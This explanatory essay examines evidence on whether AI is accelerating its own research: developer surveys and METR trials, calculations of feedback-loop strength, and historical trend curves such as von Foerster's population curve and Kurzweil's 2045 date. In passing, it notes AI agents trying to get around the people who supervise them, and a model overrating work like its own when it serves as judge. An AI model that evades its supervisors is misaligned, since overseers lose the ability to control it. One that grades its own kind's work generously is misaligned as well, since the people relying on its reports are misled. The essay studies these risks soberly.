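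METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count time saved on tasks they took on only because they had AI. In March, Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking about projects respondents would have worked on even without AI, but it admits that many may not have thought such subtleties through. METR would rather ask managers, who have to judge what their teams' work is worth. A survey's estimate can also become too low within months if better models arrive, and both surveys date from the spring.

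### Randomised trials

A trial can measure AI's effect on working time without relying on people's guesses. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, then compared how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had thought AI made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

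This result is now dated. The developers used the tools of early 2025 on projects they already knew well. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The figures below come from that report.

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
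| Ten from the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, and 18% less time is a speed-up of only 1.2 times. But METR says these results are unreliable and probably understate the speed-up. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

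A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the total falls from 80 hours to 72, and the measured saving is only 10%.

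Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes, because developers do other things while an agent works. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to forbid some people to use AI for any of their work, but that would deter even more people from taking part. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so trials of this kind may keep failing as their results become more important.

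### From faster coding to faster research

All these figures concern people's tasks. An intelligence explosion depends on the speed of research, and there are two steps between them.

Amdahl's law applies to a researcher's week too. Suppose she works 40 hours and spends 16 of them on code and the other 24 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes her coding four times as fast, it takes 4 hours instead of 16. She finishes the week's work in 28 hours, so she is about 1.4 times as productive. If she needs another 4 hours to review what the AI wrote, the figure falls to 1.25. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

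The table repeats the calculation, without the extra review, for other divisions of the week.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding is 4 times as fast | Coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 40% | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 75% | 2.3× | 4.0× |

The second step is to estimate how much faster researchers speed up research as a whole, since they don't have any more chips for experiments. If labour and computing power combine according to the CES formula with ρ = 0, and computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the researchers' 1.4-fold gain raises research effort by only about 13%. Even if Anthropic's figure of 4 times applied to everything its researchers do, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.6. With METR's figure of 1.4 to 2 times, the factor would be between 1.1 and 1.3.

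This calculation can also underestimate the gain. The table assumes that the researcher does the same mix of work as before, but she could choose projects that need more code now that it is faster to write. If code can partly replace her other work and has a weight of 40%, making coding four times as productive raises her output by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.7, instead of 1.4.

In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output. A simple formula like the one just used also gives more than a doubling if code has a weight above one-third, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The formula assumes that the extra lines are as useful as the old ones, which Anthropic doubts.

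The calculation also doesn't account for AI that does research by itself. If agents can choose and run experiments while researchers sleep, their contribution no longer depends on how researchers spend the day.

### What AI can do on its own

AI can now do extremely well on a problem with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

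A test by METR gave much less impressive results. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026 the contest's organisers had credited AI agents with four recent improvements. In July, METR (2026) asked how much money it makes sense to spend on such agents. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value until spending passes that budget, when the human becomes better value.

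For a human baseline, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then let several AI models work on the code from the contest's 78th record, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their apparent gains came from random variation in the timings and disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the models, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

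At METR's estimate of human costs, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second. METR concludes that agents working alone don't have a dramatic effect on progress in this contest. Running the agent a second time adds less than the first run did, because the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and has already found most of them.

Similar work produced a 52-fold speed-up in one test and a gain of about 1% in the other. The main difference seems to be how much people had already improved the code. A person could make Anthropic's starting code four times as fast in a day, while the speedrun code had already been through 77 records. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up. A leading laboratory's training code is probably more like the speedrun code, although people may have optimized parts of it less.

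METR's figure has its own weaknesses. The agents wasted money on experiments, though METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have got them much further. The agents would look better than they should if their developers had trained them on this contest, and worse if earlier agents had already made the easy improvements. The test also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use AI.

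Research also involves deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared Claude with researchers on this skill, using 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Claude was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. It rated Mythos Preview's idea better 64% of the time.

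The researchers were bound to do badly in this comparison because Anthropic deliberately chose cases where they had made mistakes. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that Mythos Preview would have the better idea more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of all such moments came before a wrong turn. The rise from 51% to 64% within about five months is still a sign of progress, since Anthropic gave every model the same test.

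In one Anthropic project, Claude agents chose all the experiments in a study of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the study's floor and ceiling scores in a week, while the agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

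The companies' broader claims are harder to check. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August 2026, was below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and a model might overrate work like its own. Even an accurate index would measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements.

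OpenAI combines four tests of AI research into an "RSI Index", on which its GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 57.9 and the earlier GPT‑5.5 scored 41.7. These scores can't show that Sol is accelerating OpenAI's research "across the board", though the company presents them as evidence that it is. The cheaper Terra model scored 56.3 and beat Sol on two of the tests. OpenAI also credits Sol with autonomously making several real efficiency improvements. Such examples show that AI can contribute to research, but companies naturally publish their successes, and a list of successes doesn't show how much of the research would have happened without AI.

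### The overall pace

The most direct approach is to measure whether AI is improving faster. This measure includes everything the other measures miss, from better choices by managers to work that agents do alone. It also includes factors unrelated to AI's contribution, such as more chips and staff, and it works only after the new models exist.

The strongest evidence of this kind is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure includes speedup from all causes, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution. If faster growth in chips and staff alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast, for example, AI's contribution would be 1.9 divided by 1.4, or a factor of about 1.36. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of progress that the company can attribute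 to AI.

Anthropic's finding may be consistent with researchers' belief that they are four times as productive. In the earlier calculation, a true fourfold gain for every researcher raised research effort only 1.6-fold. The finding is also compatible with a much smaller effect, or with one that started too recently to count as sustained.

Companies could narrow the range fairly easily. They could publish how their researchers spend their time and how their research spending divides between people and computing power, since the worked example depends on both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. They also want a randomised trial of what a more capable model adds, which might be easier to run than METR's trial because nobody would have to give up AI altogether. It would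 also help to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as other AI research, and how often AI agents try to get around the people who supervise them.

### Has anyone observed the loop?

In late 2025 some sceptics argued that there was nothing to measure. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He argued that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had created every major new design.

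If the claim is that no AI has kept improving itself without human direction, no measurement since then contradicts it. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that could design its own successor unaided. The agents in the NanoGPT contest ran out of ideas after spending a few thousand dollars, much as he would have expected. None of these measurements includes an AI inventing something as important as the transformer.

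AI already contributes to its own improvement. AI agents have improved training code, and at Anthropic they write most of the software that the next models depend on. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, even if its effect on the pace of research is still modest.

Some of El Louadi's evidence couldn't have revealed such a loop. His chart shows steady progress with no acceleration, but he used a standard formula to calculate how well models should perform given the growth in training compute, instead of plotting the results of actual models. The formula leaves out improvements in algorithms, so the line would have looked the same however much AI had helped to find them.

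He also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold. Rising costs are a fair reason to suspect diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, even if the models are improving at a faster rate.

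## Calculating the strength of the whole loop

Three calculations from September and October 2026 estimate loop strength, which must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues got 0.56 on generous assumptions, the futurist Ramez Naam judged the loop five to ten times too weak, and Karthik Tadepalli of the think tank GovAI found it almost exactly at the threshold. Most of the disagreement concerns how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves.

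### What one benchmark point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. They use the same figure for research effort, because the number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. That makes r, the returns to research, equal to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then need to know how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, which is 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency also raises the score by 4.5 points.

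They had almost no evidence on how much research effort an extra ECI point adds, so they calculated how much it would have to add. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. The threshold is therefore reached when the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency double research effort, or about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

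To estimate how close Anthropic might be, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift then, and accept for the sake of argument the fourfold uplift that its staff reported in 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by 16 gives about 0.087, or 9% a point. Loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

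The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | If r = 1.5 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.6× | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 2× | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 4× | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

Even a fourfold gain is too small unless r is close to 2. An r of 2 is possible if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses. But at 4.5 points per doubling, tenfold growth would add 15 ECI points a year through better algorithms alone. Anthropic took more than a year to gain its 16 points, and it was also increasing its training compute. If efficiency grows that fast, each doubling probably adds fewer than 4.5 points, which would cancel part of the increase in r.

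The fourfold figure is also too high to use here, because it describes researchers' output, and research effort also depends on computing power. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as before, research effort rises only 1.6-fold and loop strength drops to 0.19. In addition, the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In their METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

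### Why the average may hide a rise

The figure of 9% a point is an average over 16 points. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain in research effort, the average would be the same, but each of those points would have added 17%, and loop strength over that half would have been 1.13.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per ECI point is growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also offer a formula that suggests why. It sets the gain per point equal to the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by how many extra copies of the AI one point is worth. Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work at Epoch AI implies that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies.

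At the upper estimate, a laboratory that spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers gains 3% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.2. If it spends half its budget this way, it gains 15% per point and comes close to the threshold. At the lower estimate, even spending the entire budget this way would leave it just short of the threshold. The 2023 work is out of date, and the formula assumes that laboratories divide their money efficiently. Still, these shares can change quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase for internal coding showed.

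### A loop five to ten times too weak

In a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam wrote that on the best current data the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the table's terms, with r at 1, the loop would have that strength if AI had raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. Those inputs are plausible. A fourfold uplift for researchers amounts to a factor of 1.6 after allowing for computing power.

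Naam's own evidence is about how little research AI completes without help. On internal research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded unaided 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the earlier months. METR's tests put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at three hours. Naam estimates four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from its ECI score, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the time horizon. That is 16 times the figure from OpenAI's data. He also points to an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

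As he says, the OpenAI and METR tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The data are good evidence that AI does not yet do research by itself. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an AI that needs help with one task in five can still make its user much faster. The lack of improvement by July is stronger evidence against a strong loop, unless researchers were giving better models harder tasks.

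According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, which counts against his claim. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

These findings allow a rough check on the other estimates. Suppose efficiency was tripling each year and training compute was growing 4.5-fold, so that better algorithms accounted for 42% of progress. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have been improving 2.7 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor over 16 ECI points, loop strength is 0.40 with r at 1. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential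 RSI in 2027* gives METR's interval for the overall pace as about 1.3 to 3 times, which implies a loop strength of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

So Naam's range looks a little low for Anthropic, but loop strength there still appears to be below 1. This result depends on private data, on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, and on when the gain arrived. If the gain came over eight points instead of 16, loop strength would be 0.8.

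In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam extends his argument to a future in which AI does all the research, and says that full autonomy wouldn't eliminate diminishing returns. That is true, but r already accounts for them, and r equals the loop's strength if AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. For a fully automated loop to be five to ten times too weak, either r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2, below the 0.27 estimated for the whole American economy, or a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to weaken the loop to that level.

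Naam makes a better argument in the follow-up post. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel often solves problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. If that is also true of AI research, a more efficient model that lets a laboratory run twice as many copies doesn't double the laboratory's useful labour. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

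### More tasks and more labour

Tadepalli also doubts that more researchers can always make up for less ability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli avoids this implication by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI can do.

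An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research. With Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks can substitute for one another, automating half the tasks allows at most 5.9 times the research that people could do alone, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370 times. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 1,000 can then never do more than the work of 2,000 researchers.

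Each condition becomes a ratio that has to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon / [(1 − σ) × growth of research staff]

Efficiency returns are much like r, except that they concern the compute needed to run AI rather than train it. Capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The number k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At his central value of k, every doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work people still have to do.

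| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5× a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4× a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 (6.9× a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| s, the share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, how well tasks substitute for one another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

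The growth rates are natural logarithms. Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Since the lower ratio determines whether progress keeps accelerating, the central estimate only just implies an explosion.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from these ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse happened. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the combinations, so he considers it the more likely limit. He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

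Capability's lead over efficiency is less secure than the estimates of 3.45 and 1.07 suggest. The median for capability in the simulation was only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them. Tadepalli estimated k from just 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours. If he had included every task over one hour, k would have been 0.52 and capability returns about 1.4. Naam's comparison also matters, though a constant gap between benchmark tasks and real research would not change the estimate, since only the growth of the time horizon enters the formula. But if the horizon for real research has hardly grown, as OpenAI's data may indicate, capability could be a tighter limit than efficiency.

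The efficiency figure is also fragile, because it depends on which estimates are included and how research effort is measured. Half its weight comes from an estimate that efficiency improves 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models, adjusted for better hardware. Three estimates from training share the other half. One of them is only 1.1 times a year, because it excludes gains that depend on scale. Without it, efficiency returns would be 1.26. If research effort included computing power for experiments as well as staff, returns would be 0.80.

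### Why the verdicts differ

Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1 is almost the same as Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, but their conclusions differ because they describe different stages of automation. In the calculation that gives a loop strength of 0.56, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, even with the generous fourfold uplift. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the trends lead once AI can do nearly every task. If efficiency is still the tighter limit by then, doubling it doubles research effort. The loop strength could therefore be 0.56 today and 1.07 later.

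| | Cunningham and colleagues | Naam | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop strength | 0.56 with a 4× uplift | 0.1–0.2 | 1.07 |
| Stage of automation | 2025–2026 | Today, with an argument about full autonomy | Nearly all tasks automated |
| Evidence on capability | ECI score | Unaided success on real research tasks, alongside benchmarks | Time horizon, converted into a share of tasks |
| Most sensitive to | Research effort gained per ECI point | Research effort gained from AI today; r under full autonomy | Growth of efficiency |

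In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of input combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The result also depends on what a model holds fixed. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so a shortage of it can't stop an explosion in the model. He also counts superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

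Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 leaves out the money that better AI can bring in. Their fuller formula includes it, because that money can buy more chips for both training and research. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, the total reaches 1 once each ECI point raises the budget for new computing power by about 4%. With a twofold uplift instead of a fourfold one, the budget would have to rise by 6.6% per point. Cunningham and colleagues report that laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so such increases are plausible. But investors provide much of the money, and nobody has measured how much their decisions depend on AI capability.

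### What the laboratories could publish

Laboratories already hold much of the information that would narrow these estimates. The table lists requests from Cunningham and colleagues and gaps in the other evidence.

| Unpublished data | What they would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models released since 2024, including post-training | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r |
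| Gains from better algorithms at several model sizes | Whether a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of compute |
| Compute needed to run frontier models at a fixed level of performance, year by year | Tadepalli's efficiency returns |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments, running AI and data, with the prices paid | Growth of research effort, and the weight of AI labour in it |
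| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of research labour, which total headcount measures badly |
| Change in research output when staff move to a more capable model | Whether an ECI point adds 15% to research effort |
| Results per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How quickly returns to AI labour diminish |
| Anthropic's list of research tasks, with its rating of each | The share of tasks AI can do, without relying on time horizons |

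For the last of these, Anthropic has already sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis from METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That conclusion bears directly on whether loop strength can keep rising, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

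Comparing two models would address the main uncertainty in the 0.56 estimate, but the models shouldn't be too similar. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so a trial comparing them would have to detect a 15% difference in research output, but METR's trial with ten returning developers had an interval 47 percentage points wide. With models 4.5 points apart, the threshold is a doubling of research effort, which would be much easier to detect.

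## Judging a trend curve that is extended into the future

Some people predict a singularity without estimating a feedback loop. They take a quantity that has grown for years, find a curve that fits it, and extend the curve. This requires no confidential data from a laboratory, but it does require the curve to continue. Five checks help:

1. Find out what the curve measures, and whether the prediction is about the same thing.
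2. Compare the range of the data with how far the prediction goes beyond it.
3. Try a rival curve on the same data.
4. Ask what would keep the growth going.
5. Decide in advance what would show that the trend has broken.

A curve from 1960 makes a good first case, because its final date has now passed.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

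N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was only about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly every time half of the remaining years go by. It is the growth equation dN/dt = kNᵖ with p just above 2, and it reaches infinity in mid-November 2026. The three researchers named Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday. He didn't really expect infinitely many people, Time reported, and used the equation to get attention for population growth.

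Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about five and a half years. The table compares the curve with the years when the population passed each billion.

| Year | Population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Yearly growth since previous row | Curve's yearly growth |
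|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | 7 | 12 | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 8 | 45 | 1.2% | 12% |

Accounts differ on when the curve failed. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the population followed it through 1973, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the curve in 1994. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dates the failure to around 2000. The growth rate showed the problem much sooner. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was below what the curve required by the late 1970s, although the population itself stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s.

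According to the same blog post, moving the final date to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit on resources and fits the population data with a curve that never reaches infinity. The margin of five and a half years covered only errors in fitting one equation, not the possibility that the equation was wrong.

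The curve also fails when extended backwards, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a rough idea of why growth should speed up. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards. Kremer turned this kind of idea into a proper model in 1993. It has two links:

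- More people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
- Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until people are back at subsistence level.

If the second link works quickly, population and technology grow at proportional rates. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which gives p = 2.

Kremer also had evidence that didn't come from the curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. His model implies that larger regions, with more people, should have developed technology faster, and the regions' technological ranking by about 1500 broadly matched that prediction. There are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals, but the comparison tests the mechanism, which a closer fit to the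 population data would not have done.

The mechanism also explains why the trend broke. Once people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. Kremer's model accounts for this by having population growth fall at high incomes. In 1960 the argument was mostly about whether food and resources would run out, and someone who watched only for shortages would have missed the fall in births that broke the trend.

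In *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's curve, Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could restore the broken link by turning money into researchers. This is the same feedback loop as in the intelligence-explosion argument. The history of population is some evidence that such a loop can run for a very long time, and also that it can stop for a reason hardly anyone anticipates.

### Kurzweil's date of 2045

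Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the pace of improvement keeps rising. His best evidence is the growth in how much computation a dollar buys. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traced this growth from the mechanical calculators of 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The overall trend continued as one kind of machine after another reached its limits.

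Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from extending that trend. He estimated the capacity of all human brains together at 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, so a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much. In 2045 the extended line crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose, but nothing becomes infinite. The line also measures only computation, which is one ingredient of intelligence.

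Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper since Kurzweil wrote, but his 2045 date also depends on how fast the price falls. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the equivalent of one brain, by around 2020, and 10²⁶ by 2045. Between those dates, the computing that $1,000 buys would have to double every nine months. If it grows by 40% a year instead, the same gain takes nearly 70 years. AI companies have made up much of the difference by spending more, but their spending can't keep growing for as long as prices can keep falling.

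The economist William Nordhaus studied the cost of computation since the 19th century and found a sharp break around the Second World War. Two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, with a bend in the 1940s, also fit the computing data and look much like one smoothly accelerating curve. If both are extended to 2045, the later line keeps its slope while the smooth curve keeps getting steeper.

Kurzweil's wider evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil drew on, objected that the pattern depends on who picks the events. Suppose a historian chooses important events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they appear to shrink to nothing at the present day. A historian in 1500 who remembered recent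 events better than distant ones would have seen the gaps shrink to nothing in 1500. Modis also found that an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, described his milestones about as well as an exponential one.

In their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a natural system such as the brain becomes harder to understand the deeper one goes, because each discovery reveals more complexity. They called this the "complexity brake". They also argued that faster hardware doesn't by itself produce the software for human-level intelligence. Kurzweil replied that software had improved enormously too, and that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks because the genome that specifies it is small.

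Part of the objection no longer applies, because developers have since trained language models without first understanding the brain. Ideas may still get harder to find, but that alone doesn't determine whether progress will slow.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus later asked what else should be happening if computing were about to transform the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he assumes that information and computing keep improving much faster than everything else. Whether the whole economy then accelerates depends on whether they can replace other goods and inputs. If they can, they take over a growing share of the economy and growth approaches their pace. If they can't, the slow parts hold everything back, like the processes that AI can't improve in the earlier examples. The main tests, mostly on American data, are these:

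| If a singularity is approaching | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products that are improving fastest | Failed |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed |
| Capital, such as machines and software, earns a rising share of income | Passed |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Passed |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises faster and faster | Failed |
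| Wages grow faster and faster | Failed |

Even the two trends that passed were slow. When Nordhaus extended them, the singularity was still about a century away.

Nordhaus's tests offer a way to check the mechanism through its side effects, without extending the main curve. His data predate today's language models, and spending on AI chips and data centres has since risen to nearly $1 trillion a year, so some of the results could change. The tests would also miss the early part of a software explosion, because a laboratory's algorithms could improve a thousandfold before national statistics on wages or productivity changed.

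### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the AI curve that people extend most often. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve passes 50%.

The tasks are mostly software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they differ from real work in ways METR itself acknowledges. A computer scores every task, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

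The rate of growth depends on where the measurement starts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In METR's January 2026 update, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Going from tasks that take a working week (40 hours) to tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings, which would take about 17 months at the 89-day rate and about three years at the 196-day rate.

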